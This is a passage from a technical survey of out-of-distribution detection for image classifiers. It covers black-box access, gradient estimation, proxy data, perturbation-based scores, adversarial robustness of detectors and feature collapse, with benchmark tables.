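This fails if the API rounds its output. The dog photograph with logits of 10, 8 and 0 has a truck probability of 0.00004. An API that rounds to three decimal places returns zero, so the truck logit that temperature scaling uses is lost.

Lee, Byun and colleagues designed a detector called MixDiff for this kind of user. It compares how the image and known ID images respond to the same perturbation:

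1. Query the API with the image and note the predicted class, for example "bus".
2. Blend the image with several auxiliary images, such as a camel, and compute an uncertainty score for each blend.
3. Blend a few known photographs of buses with the same auxiliary images. For each auxiliary image, average the outputs and compute the uncertainty of that average.
4. Subtract the second set of scores from the first, average the differences, and add a multiple of the result to the original image's uncertainty score.

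In one example, the classifier confidently labels a photograph of a train as a bus. Blending in a camel disrupts the evidence for "bus" much more in the train photograph than in a photograph of a real bus.

MixDiff was tested on five benchmarks of small photographs with CLIP, which can classify images by matching them with class names. The table gives average AUROC for different levels of access.

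| What the user sees | Comparison score | With MixDiff |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 89.6% (MCM) | 90.4% |
| Probabilities | 89.1% (entropy) | 89.9% |
| Predicted labels only | 49.8% (random scores) | 63.2% |
| Last-layer activations | 84.5% (ASH) | 90.0% |

MixDiff's gains are small when the user already has scores. MCM is a softmax score with its own temperature, so a user with unrounded probabilities could compute it without extra queries and come within 0.3 points of MixDiff's 89.9%. Access to activations improved MixDiff by only 0.1 points over access to probabilities, but this test did not include the Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbors.

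MixDiff also needs ID images from the user. Without the comparison in steps 3 and 4, its AUROC was 89.0%, no better than plain entropy. The ID images do not need labels. When Lee, Byun and colleagues instead chose unlabeled images whose outputs resembled those of the new image, AUROC was 89.7%.

### Estimating gradients from queries

Repeated queries can also replace the gradient that ODIN needs, but this takes a lot of computation. The direct way is to change one pixel value at a time and record how the output changes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a count of 120,001 calls for a color image of 200 by 200 pixels, one for the original image and one for each pixel value.

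A cheaper way is to change all the pixels at once along random directions u₁, …, u_N:

ĝ = (1/N) Σᵢ [f(x + δuᵢ) − f(x − δuᵢ)] / (2δ) · uᵢ

Here f is a probability returned by the API and δ is a small step. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, used 100 directions, and therefore 200 queries per image, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. They were trying to detect images that someone had altered so that a privacy audit would mistake them for training data, which is a different task from OOD detection. AUROC fell from 91% with exact gradients to about 82% with estimated ones.

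Estimating the gradient from API queries would probably hurt ODIN more than Gao and colleagues' detector. Their detector uses only the gradient's length, whereas ODIN needs its sign for every pixel value, which is much harder to estimate. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and 100 random directions cover little of that space. If the true gradient has roughly normal entries of similar size, the estimate gets only about 56% of the signs right, and ODIN's step raises the score by less than a fifth as much as it would with the exact gradient. Rounding by the API makes the estimate even worse, because the outputs for nearby queries differ very little.

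### Open weights without training data

A user who downloads the weights has access to logits, activations and gradients. Energy and GradNorm then need no training examples, and neither does ODIN once the user has chosen its step size. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor detectors still need the features of ID images. ReAct needs the typical size of ID activations, and CAPS needs labeled images for its class directions.

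The simplest substitute is proxy data, new images of the classes the network was trained on. The network's own predictions can label them, with some errors. A modest sample may be enough. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) fits the Mahalanobis detector's means and covariance to 15,000 ID images, and Sun and colleagues got nearly the same nearest-neighbor results when they stored only 1% of ImageNet.

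Neither result shows that images from another source work as well. A detector fitted to proxy data measures distance from that data. If a clinic fits one to photographs from its own camera, the detector will treat that camera's colors and lighting as normal. This may suit the clinic, but it can hide that the classifier was not trained on such photographs.

Some methods recover information about the training data from the network's weights. C2IR, the method in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Examples via Class-conditional Impressions Reappearing* (2023), synthesizes images for each class from the statistics stored in batch normalization layers, then uses the features of these images in place of statistics from real in-distribution (ID) data. Most vision transformers have no batch normalization, so they lack the stored averages that C2IR uses.

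*Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ClaFR, which uses the output weights instead. ClaFR finds the subspace of features that the classifier's weights respond to and projects a new feature onto it. The score is the reconstruction error, which is the size of the part lost in the projection.

In the earlier two-class example, points A, at (2, 0), and B, at (2, 1), have the same logits because the output layer uses only the first coordinate. The reconstruction error is 0 at A and 1 at B, so ClaFR can separate them using the weights instead of training data. But the weights do not determine how much ID features normally vary along the second coordinate. An error of 1 is five standard deviations in that example, but it would be unremarkable if the standard deviation were also 1. In ViT-B/16, W has 1,000 rows, one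 per class, and h has only 768 entries, so the rows may span every direction in feature space. If they do, the error is always zero unless ClaFR discards some of those directions.

### The developer and the missing OOD images

The developer has the weights, the training images and their labels, and can run every method in the table. Some methods may still work poorly because they have too little data, which may have happened with CAPS on the endoscopy images. The developer can also retrain the network, but lacks a representative sample of future OOD inputs.

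Several detectors implicitly rely on a sample of OOD data. ODIN's formula doesn't use OOD images, but Liang and colleagues used them to choose its step size ε. They tried 21 values on validation data that were half ID and half OOD, kept the one with the best detection rate, and repeated the search for each OOD dataset. The original Mahalanobis detector chose its step size and layer weights in a similar way.

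Zhang and colleagues point out that several early papers tuned their detectors on the test images. Their benchmark uses separate OOD validation images whose classes do not appear in the test sets. For ImageNet, however, the validation images are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, and the rest of OpenImage-O is a test set, so tuning still uses some information about the kind of photograph in that test set. Krumpl and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing 21 detectors that use no OOD samples for calibration.

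*Generalized ODIN* chooses the step size from ID validation images alone, without their labels:

ε* = the ε that maximizes Σ S(x′) over the ID validation images

Here x′ is the image after a step of size ε. The search covers only six values of ε, from 0.0025 to 0.08, and the temperature stays at 1000. This assumes that ID scores rise more than OOD scores, so the step that raises ID scores most should separate the two groups well. The method doesn't test this assumption, and it would also select a step that raised OOD scores just as much.

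The next table compares AUROC with and without OOD tuning data for DenseNet classifiers. The Mahalanobis version without OOD tuning data also weights every layer equally.

| Training data | OOD images | ODIN, OOD tuning | ODIN, ID only | Mahalanobis, OOD tuning | Mahalanobis, ID only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 98.5% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 99.2% | 92.9% | 99.3% | 98.2% |
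| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 95.5% | 89.6% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 85.2% | 91.1% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 85.5% | 93.0% | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 93.8% | 85.6% | 97.2% | 89.9% |

When tuned without OOD data, ODIN lost six to eight points on CIFAR-10. Mahalanobis lost little except on house numbers with CIFAR-100, where its FPR95 rose from 17.5% to 56.7%. The figures with OOD tuning come from separately trained networks in an earlier paper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of OOD data. ODIN even improved on two of the CIFAR-100 tests. Having less information cannot explain that, so other differences, such as the network or the range of step sizes, must have contributed.

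Methods tuned on ID data also do not always outperform MSP. In another test, the researchers trained a classifier on photographs from 173 classes and used photographs from 172 other classes as OOD images. MSP had an AUROC of 75.1%, compared with 69.9% for ODIN and 53.6% for Mahalanobis.

Other detectors have settings with the same problem. ROSS, for example, had an AUROC of only 58.8% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images when its noise level was set to 0.25. Users can avoid searching for a value by using the published default of 0.1, but a network with different inputs may need a different value, and measuring detection performance requires some OOD images.

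### Memory and time

Detectors that store a summary of the training data need less memory than those that store a record for each training image. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector stores 1,000 class means and one covariance matrix, or about 6.2 million numbers. At four bytes each, these take up 25 MB regardless of the training set's size. A nearest-neighbor detector needs about 10 GB to store the features of all 1.2 million training images, or about 100 MB for a 1% sample. ReAct stores one number and energy stores none.

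*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) measured storage and computation time on small networks. In the table, storage includes the network itself, and time is relative to that of the energy score.

| Dataset | Energy, storage | Mahalanobis, storage | Nearest neighbors, storage | Mahalanobis, time | Nearest neighbors, time |
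|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 18.7 MB | 21.2 MB | 229.7 MB | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 18.8 MB | 23.6 MB | 217.1 MB | 1.40 | 1.21 |
| TU Berlin (sketches) | 9.6 MB | 12.7 MB | 40.8 MB | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| ModelNet10 (3D shapes) | 5.6 MB | 10.9 MB | 12.6 MB | 1.05 | 1.04 |

ReAct used as much storage as the energy score and took about the same time. These timings come from a search that scores each input under many rotations and other transformations, so they only roughly indicate how long a single score takes. The Mahalanobis detector in this comparison also combined several layers, which makes it slower than the last-layer version. Searching the stored features took a noticeable share of the time only when the network was very fast. On an ImageNet classifier with fewer than 100,000 stored images, a nearest-neighbor score took less than 5% longer than the energy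 score.

Perturbing the input takes little memory but more computation. ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass per image. ROSS runs the network on 25 noisy copies of each image, which a graphics processor can handle together. On CIFAR-10, Stoica and colleagues measured 11.4 milliseconds per image for ROSS and 9.6 for MSP, an increase of about 20%. The increase is this small only when the processor has spare capacity. With a large network that already keeps the processor busy, ROSS could take close to 25 times as long, and an API that charges per image would charge for all 25 copies. Using five copies instead of 25 changed AUROC by less than one point in their attack tests on CIFAR-10, so a user who pays per query could reduce the cost by four fifths.

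## Whether perturbations reveal anything the features do not

Running a network on 25 noisy copies of an image is worth the extra computation only if the copies provide information that the ordinary run lacks. The network's response to perturbation, which perturbation-based detectors treat as new evidence, may follow entirely from numbers already computed in the ordinary run. A detector could then calculate the response without perturbing anything.

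GradNorm's gradient reduces to feature size times an output term, and Igoe and colleagues found that simpler formulas without gradients did at least as well. This supports the view that gradients reveal nothing the features do not. Whether perturbations reveal anything more depends on whether the detector changes the final feature or the input.

### Changing the final feature

Let F be the part of the network that comes after the feature h. Suppose a detector uses a fixed rule to choose a change δ(h), reruns F and scores the difference:

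S(x) = F(h + δ(h)) − F(h)

The right-hand side depends on the input x only through h, so two inputs with the same feature always get the same score, even if the detector makes several changes in a row or combines the responses in a complicated way. Randomness doesn't help either. P-OCS, the detector of Huang and colleagues, multiplies part of the feature by a random matrix, but it draws the matrix independently of the input, so the matrix contains no information about whether the input is novel.

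Perturbing h therefore cannot beat the ideal ranking of features by their ratio of ID to OOD density. But real detectors fall short of that ideal, and a perturbation may come closer to it than a Mahalanobis distance does by making the information already in h easier to use.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this distinction precise by measuring what an observer limited to certain kinds of prediction can learn from data. An encrypted message and its decryption contain the same information, but only the decrypted text is useful to someone who can't break the code. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies the idea to features, which can make information easier to use but cannot create it.

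For example, suppose ID features lie on a circle of radius 1 and OOD features on a circle of radius 2 with the same center. A detector that thresholds a weighted sum of the two coordinates has an AUROC of 50%. One that thresholds the distance from the center has an AUROC of 100%, even though that distance is a function of the same two coordinates.

### A fixed direction and a linear output layer

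Some changes to h are useless even in this weaker sense. Suppose the output layer is linear, so that the logit of the predicted class c is z_c = w·h + b, and the detector adds a fixed class direction v with strength β. The logit changes by

Δz_c = w·(h + βv) + b − (w·h + b) = βw·v

Adding βv to a feature changes the logit by βw·v, which doesn't depend on the feature. Take w = (1, 0.5), v = (0.6, 0.8), β = 2 and b = 0. The logit of an ID feature at (4, 1) rises from 4.5 to 6.5, and that of an OOD feature at (1, 3) rises from 2.5 to 4.5. Both rise by 2, as would the logit of any other input that the network assigned to this class. The change in softmax probability would differ between the two, but only because their original logits differ, and a detector can read those without a perturbation.

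CAPS, the detector of Chhetri and colleagues, adds such a direction, but LayerNorm prevents this problem by making the response depend on the activation's standard deviation σ and its alignment with v. Doubling every entry of h barely changes the logits but halves the response to a small perturbation, so CAPS can detect a difference that no output-based score can.

However, the difference is still present in h. For small perturbations, a detector could calculate σ and the alignment directly and put them into the formula without rerunning anything. Chhetri and colleagues' comparison includes no such detector, so it doesn't show whether the perturbation works better than the direct calculation.

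The cancellation also requires the change to be the same for every input in the class. Clipping large entries, as ReAct does, or zeroing selected ones, as Gu and colleagues do, changes the logit by an amount that depends on h even when the output layer is linear. The response to a perturbation at an earlier layer depends on that layer's activations, which may contain information missing from h.

### Changing the input

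The feature h does not determine how a network responds to an input perturbation. Consider a toy backbone that maps a single pixel value x to the feature h = x². The inputs 1 and −1 both have the feature 1, so no detector that reads only h can separate them. Adding 0.1 to each input changes the features to 1.21 and 0.81. The perturbation separates the inputs because the backbone's slope is different at 1 and −1.

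In a real network, the corresponding quantity is the Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which each activation changes with each pixel. *DUO* (2026) estimates its dominant directions in a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. It shifts a noisy image slightly in several random directions, records how the activations at an intermediate layer respond, and scores the image by the strength of the largest responses. It uses this sensitivity alongside the model's error in reconstructing the image, because that error does not measure how sensitive the activations are.

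Most standard detectors don't measure how a network responds to perturbations. Of the 11 scores in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026), only ODIN required the original pixels; the other ten used stored features.

Input perturbations can therefore reveal something the final feature does not. But this helps detection only if ID and OOD inputs with similar features tend to have different slopes, which isn't mathematically guaranteed.

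### When a perturbation can flip the label

The simplest response to measure is whether the predicted label changes. Kalita and Singh (2026) proved in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that whether it changes depends heavily on a number already in the network's ordinary output.

Let ŷ be the predicted class and let the margin γ be the gap between its logit and the next largest. A perturbation changes the logits from z to z′, and the displacement is Δ = z′ − z. If the label flips, some other class j now has a logit at least as large as that of ŷ:

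0 ≤ z′ⱼ − z′_ŷ = (zⱼ − z_ŷ) + (Δⱼ − Δ_ŷ)

Before the perturbation, class j was at least γ below ŷ, so zⱼ − z_ŷ ≤ −γ. Rearranging gives

γ ≤ Δⱼ − Δ_ŷ ≤ |Δⱼ| + |Δ_ŷ|

For any two numbers a and b, (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), because the difference between the two sides is (a − b)². Applying this to the two absolute values gives

γ ≤ √2 · √(Δⱼ² + Δ_ŷ²) ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

The last step holds because ‖Δ‖ includes the changes in all the logits. A label can therefore flip only if the margin is at most √2‖Δ‖. With logits of 6, 3 and 1, the margin is 3, so a flip requires ‖Δ‖ to be at least 3/√2, or about 2.12. The change (−1.5, +1.5, 0) has exactly this length and produces a tie at 4.5. The inequality holds for every classifier and perturbation.

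The ordinary output already contains the margin, so any new information must come from the displacement. Suppose that, among images with the same original logits, the displacement is unrelated to whether the prediction is correct. Kalita and Singh proved that no score built from the responses can then find errors better than the best score built from the original logits.

To test this condition, they sorted images into ten groups by margin and measured how well the displacement separated correct from incorrect predictions within each group. The AUROC averaged 51.5% and exceeded 50% in only 37 of 84 runs. On ordinary images, the perturbations moved correct and incorrect predictions by similar amounts.

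The inequality also lets a detector predict stability without perturbing the new image. Kalita and Singh measured displacements on a separate set of unlabeled images and used them to set a margin threshold. If new images come from the same distribution, at most 5% of them should pass the threshold and still change label. In the tests, 23% of images passed, and only 0.02% passed and changed label. The share that passed ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, a set of larger photographs.

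### Consistency compared with confidence

Kalita and Singh's main experiment compared how well a consistency score and MSP find a classifier's mistakes. They made six altered copies of each image by rotating it two degrees, raising the brightness, raising the contrast, adding noise, blurring it and compressing it as a JPEG. Label stability is the share of copies that keep the original label. The consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus the mean change in confidence. If five of six copies keep the label and confidence changes by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.94)/2, or about 0.89.

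The table gives average AUROC over 201 evaluations. The frozen networks kept a backbone pretrained on ImageNet and learned only a new output layer.

| Networks | Evaluations | MSP | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 87.6% | 81.9% | 70.0% |
| Frozen transformers | 36 | 89.1% | 85.5% | 70.7% |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 92.0% | 90.4% | 78.1% |
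| Mix of 13 architectures | 39 | 86.5% | 77.8% | 70.4% |
| Small ensembles | 36 | 85.1% | 78.6% | 67.8% |

Consistency did worse than MSP in every group. On the frozen convolutional networks it was 5.7 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.3 to 7.3 points, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, label stability had an AUROC of 50.8%, compared with 77.3% for the margin. Stronger perturbations made the consistency score worse.

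However, averaging the confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies raised AUROC from 92.0% to 93.9% on the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10. Kalita and Singh consider this compatible with redundancy, because averaging can give a better estimate of what the original output already expresses. If the copies were redundant, some function of the original logits would do at least as well, so either MSP makes poor use of those logits or the copies contain new information. The test within margin groups can't show which is true, because it used different perturbations and only frozen networks.

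### Noise and adversarial attacks

The redundancy can disappear when something has corrupted the original output. On images with four kinds of added noise, the consistency score detected errors better than the margin, by 5 to 11 points of AUROC. Blurring was the most useful perturbation, and a score based on it alone reached 87.8%, versus 75.3% for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterward probably depended on it.

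This advantage is hard to use in practice. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine consistency with confidence. When they trained it on labeled images with the same corruption as the test images, adding consistency improved AUROC under noise by 13 points. The gain was 0.9 points when they trained it only on clean images and 0.2 points when they trained it on other families of corruption, such as blur and weather effects.

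Adversarial attacks gave a larger effect. The attacks targeted the classifier, not the detector, and changed each pixel by at most 2, 4 or 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The table gives AUROC for separating clean CIFAR-10 images from attacked ones, and from two sets of OOD images. Feature displacement is how far h moves under the six perturbations.

| Score | Attack, limit 2 | Attack, limit 4 | Attack, limit 8 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
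|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.0% | 10.5% | 2.3% | 89.0% | 85.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 72.3% | 80.0% | 87.5% | 88.9% | 80.1% |
| Consistency, all six perturbations | 82.9% | 80.0% | 72.6% | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| Consistency, added noise only | 58.3% | 22.4% | 6.1% | 91.0% | 84.6% |
| Feature displacement | 91.4% | 93.6% | 88.8% | 76.8% | 81.1% |

MSP fell below chance because the attacks gave the wrong class a very high probability. Feature displacement beat every other score at all three limits, and it beat the Mahalanobis distance by 19 points at the lowest limit. This is the study's best evidence that an input perturbation can add to what the feature provides. It isn't proof, because another function of h might detect the attacks better than the Mahalanobis distance does.

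An attacker who knows about the consistency score can also make the altered image stable. On four of the networks, with a limit of 4, such an attack reduced the score's AUROC from 81% to 9%. But requiring stability also meant that only 6% of attacks changed the classifier's prediction, down from 98%. An attack that balanced the two aims changed the prediction 70% of the time and left AUROC at 67%.

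It is unclear from these figures whether perturbations help detect new classes. Most of the study concerns misclassified, corrupted or attacked images. The relevant test for new classes is whether ID and OOD images with the same logits respond differently, but within margin groups Kalita and Singh compared only correct and incorrect predictions on ID images. They tested new classes directly only on CIFAR-10 networks, with results in the last two columns of the table. The full consistency score did worse than MSP on both OOD sets, while added noise alone did better on house numbers, a result Kalita and Singh had not predicted. Results for the noise-based detector ROSS were also mixed. Its instability measure was above chance on CIFAR-10 but below chance on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

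### Adding probes to the energy score

TriScore tests this more directly on new classes, because Gursoy and Mansard measured the effect of combining its two measures of fragility with the energy score. The boundary probe defines the lead as the gap between the largest logit and the average of the next four. If the lead is 4 and its gradient with respect to h has length 2, the feature would have to move about 2 units to eliminate the lead. The consistency probe compares the image with mirrored and cropped copies. TriScore gives more weight to signals that are unusually high compared with those of ID images.

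The table gives average AUROC over four ImageNet networks.

| Signals | Ordinary OOD images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 80.8% | 61.0% |
| Energy and consistency probe | 81.5% | 61.3% |
| Energy and boundary probe | 81.9% | 64.0% |
| All three, equal weights | 82.9% | 61.9% |
| All three, TriScore's weights | 82.7% | 65.8% |

On ordinary OOD images, the probes together added about two points of AUROC. They also reduced the share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images, from 65.0% to 53.5%. But ViM, which uses no perturbations, averaged 85.4% AUROC on the same networks. On attacked images, the probes added nearly five points, but that gain depended on how the signals were weighted. With equal weights, adding the consistency probe to the other two signals reduced AUROC from 64.0% to 61.9%.

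Small differences in this table may not be reliable, because Gursoy and Mansard report an AUROC of 76.8% for the boundary probe alone on ordinary OOD images in this set of tests but 84.5% in another, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

The boundary probe largely repeats softmax confidence (MSP) on clean images. After Gursoy and Mansard removed the part of the probe's score that a linear function of MSP could predict, the remainder detected the classifier's mistakes with an AUROC of only 52% to 59%. It still separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 55% to 70%. The overlap on clean images is unsurprising when h feeds directly into a linear output layer, because the gradient of the lead then depends only on which five classes have the largest logits. For any one image, the probe is therefore the lead divided by a constant for those classes.

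Combining different scores also helps without any perturbation. A combination of GEN, MSP and the nearest-neighbor distance averaged 66.8% on attacked images, one point above TriScore, although its result on its worst network was lower (61.1% against 62.1%). Part of TriScore's gain therefore comes from combining signals that fail on different images, which does not require perturbation. Unlike TriScore, however, this combination needs the stored training features.

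In a separate experiment, Gursoy and Mansard gave the attacker full knowledge of TriScore. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ID images, the best attack on each network left 86% to 99% of images both misclassified and undetected.

### Moving features toward the known classes

A detector can also use h as the starting point of a path. *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) treated the known classes as valleys in a landscape and let each feature roll toward them under Hamiltonian dynamics, the equations of frictionless motion. The score was the highest similarity to any class along the path. ID features should reach a valley more easily, so their scores should rise more.

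No score can fall, because the path includes its starting point. But AUROC depends on the order of the scores. Suppose an ID image scores 0.70 and an OOD image 0.65. If the motion raises them to 0.75 and 0.80, both look more familiar, but the detector now ranks them in the wrong order. Apart from ties, the change in AUROC equals the share of ID–OOD pairs whose order the motion corrects minus the share whose order it makes wrong.

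The best path length raised AUROC by 0.1 to 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, but lowered it on the full ImageNet by 1.6 points for near-OOD images and 3.1 points for far-OOD images. These figures favor the method because Wang and Xiao chose the best of three path lengths after seeing the results.

They also tried a rule that pulls each feature only toward the class it currently resembles most. After they tuned it on ImageNet, it raised AUROC from 71.8% to 72.9% on held-out ImageNet data. The same rule and path length reduced AUROC on all three other datasets, by 0.4 to 1.4 points. The most similar class never changed along any of the 20,205 paths they checked, so switching between classes cannot explain the losses.

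Wang and Xiao proved that no deterministic refinement of a score can improve AUROC for every choice of ID and OOD data. If the refinement never changes the order of two inputs with different scores, AUROC stays the same whenever the original score has no ties. If it reverses even one pair, AUROC falls from 100% to 0% when the higher-scoring input is the only ID input and the other is the only OOD input. The theorem also applies to refinements that involve no perturbation, and it does not rule out large gains on realistic data.

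Improving the static score helped much more than moving the features. On ImageNet validation images, the static score had an AUROC of 73.2%. Using the same distance scale for every class raised it to 87.1%, and replacing the stored training features with one center per class raised it to 90.2%.

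## Whether the features preserve what makes an input new

Even a better static score can use only the differences that remain in the features. Training optimizes the backbone to separate the known classes, so properties that don't help with this may be missing from h. If a new class differs from the known ones only in missing properties, its images get features similar to those of known classes, and density-based detectors accept them. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether a better backbone prevents it.

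### Feature collapse

Suppose a factory trains a classifier to separate square tiles from round ones, and every tile in the training photographs is white. Color doesn't help tell the shapes apart, so the backbone may compute h from shape alone. A red square tile then has the same feature as a white one, and therefore the same logits, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbor distance. Mapping ID and OOD inputs to nearly the same features is called feature collapse.

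Perturbing the input doesn't help when the collapse is complete. If h depends only on shape, a small change in shape moves the features of the red and white tiles equally, and a change in color moves neither. With the earlier toy backbone h = x², perturbation could help because two inputs had the same feature but different slopes.

Partial collapse harms some detectors less than others. Suppose white and red tiles differ by 0.01 along one coordinate of h, and white tiles vary along it with a standard deviation of only 0.001. The red tile is ten standard deviations away, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 100. A nearest-neighbor detector weights all directions equally, so the color difference barely affects its score if differences in shape change h by whole units. The Mahalanobis detector can lose the signal too, because many versions add a small constant to every variance to make the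 covariance matrix safe to invert. A constant of 0.0001 lowers the squared distance from 100 to 0.99.

Li and colleagues showed a similar overlap with real photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and tested it on dogs. The training task doesn't require features that separate cats from dogs. In a two-dimensional projection, the dog features almost entirely overlapped with the cat features, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

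High accuracy does not rule out feature collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares two networks on a toy dataset of two interleaved crescents. Both reached about 99% accuracy, but one had collapsed features, while the other became uncertain away from the data.

One remedy is the spectral normalization in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, which encourages distances between features to follow distances between inputs:

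K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

Here d is a distance between inputs, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound prevents different inputs from sharing a feature, so the red and white tiles would need different features. But the constraint helps only if d reflects the differences that matter, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a suitable distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. Two photographs of one tile under different lighting may differ more in their pixels than photographs of a sound tile and a cracked one do.

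In the experiments in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023), such constraints reduced collapse, mostly because of the connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Also training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse, and some properties irrelevant to the classes still disappeared completely.

### Training on a narrow domain

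Collapse should be worst when all the training images come from one narrow domain, such as microscope slides. Whatever distinguishes slides from the rest of the world is the same for every class, so it doesn't help to classify them. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, proved a version of this for an idealized form of training that minimizes

I(x; h) − β · I(h; y)

I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term measures how much the feature reveals about the image, the second measures how much it reveals about the class y, and β sets the trade-off. Keeping a property that carries no information about the class raises the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so the best feature omits that property entirely. But ordinary training doesn't minimize this quantity, and Yang and colleagues accept that full compression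 may not occur in practice. Training also controls the features only of images from the training domain, so an image from elsewhere may still have unusual features.

They tested the idea on 11 narrow datasets, including colon tissue, satellite images and playing cards. In each, they held out a third of the classes as new classes from the same domain. For images from other domains, they used digits, house numbers, textures, chest X-rays and everyday photographs. Yang and colleagues count flagged ID images as false positives, so FPR95 here is the share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. The table gives averages over ten of the datasets for a ResNet-50. Its last two rows also use DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels on a broad collection of images.

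| Detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Energy | 65.3% | 41.4% |
| k-nearest neighbors | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| k-nearest neighbors on DINOv2 features | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 filter, then k-nearest neighbors | 64.3% | 2.5% |

DINOv2's features separated other domains almost perfectly, so the ordinary classifiers were missing differences that are easy to detect. But the features of the network trained on colon tissue still contained a usable difference that its output didn't show. That network's FPR95 on textures was 96.1% with MSP and 13.2% with the Mahalanobis distance. Its loss of information was therefore much milder than the total loss in the theorem.

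DINOv2 was the worst choice for detecting new classes within a domain, because its pretraining did little to train it to separate one kind of tissue from another. The filter in the last row uses DINOv2 only to reject images from other domains, and uses the classifier's own features for the remaining images. This nearly solved the detection of images from other domains but did not improve the detection of new classes.

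In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) examined the geometry behind these failures. They measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions that contain a substantial share of the variance. In six of eight narrow datasets, this rank was about equal to the number of classes, although h had 2,048 entries. In the extreme case, called neural collapse, the features of each class converge on a single point late in training. Some signal survived outside the main directions, where OOD images had more of their feature than ID images did in 38 of 40 data splits.

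Starting from a rich representation did not prevent the problem. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained DINOv2 on narrow data, its effective rank fell and FPR95 tended to rise. They then trained classifiers on both the usual task and reproducing the part of DINOv2's features that doesn't separate the classes, which reduced the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 on other domains by 11.6 points on average. However, effective rank doesn't fully explain the differences in FPR95. A dataset of rock photographs had by far the highest effective rank for its number of classes, yet in the 2025 results its Mahalanobis FPR95 on other domains was 44.2%, compared with 3.8% for kidney tissue.

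### The "wrong questions" argument

Li and colleagues conclude more generally that a classifier trained only on known classes is the wrong tool for OOD detection. Density-based detectors measure whether features are unusual, and output-based scores measure whether the label is uncertain. Neither measures the probability that an input came from a different distribution, and better scoring formulas don't change this.

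One test of output-based scores used a small network trained to separate automobiles from trucks. When given dogs, the network classified many of them as trucks, and its confidence on dogs was nearly indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks. A confidence threshold therefore cannot remove the dogs without also removing trucks.

They separated two sources of error in density-based detectors. The features of ID and OOD images may be indistinguishable, or they may differ but variation in irrelevant directions hides the difference. To estimate the first error, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images and tested it on new images from the same two groups. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector has no OOD images to learn from, and they treat the oracle's error as irreducible.

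To estimate the second error, they reduced the features to 32, 64, 128 or 256 main directions and kept the number that gave the Mahalanobis detector its highest AUROC on the OOD test set. Across four ImageNet networks, this raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. The choice did not transfer between OOD datasets, so it cannot be made from ID data alone. On a small vision transformer, the 32 directions that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD, a set of object classes outside ImageNet's thousand, worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist.

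Li and colleagues also found drawbacks in remedies that do use OOD examples. Training a network to be uncertain about a set of outliers improved detection of most kinds of new classes, but it lowered accuracy by over 10% on ID classes whose appearance had changed. Adding an "other" class worked only when the new images resembled the examples used to train that class. For instance, a network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", detected bottles and cans well but not hamsters and mice.

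*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* shows that no detector fitted to ID data alone can be best for every kind of OOD data. This is a weaker result than the title suggests, because a detector can be useful without being best for every kind. The "irreducible" error is also irreducible only for linear classifiers. In the earlier example of two circles, a linear classifier does no better than chance, although the same features allow perfect detection. The oracle's error can therefore overstate how much information the features have lost.

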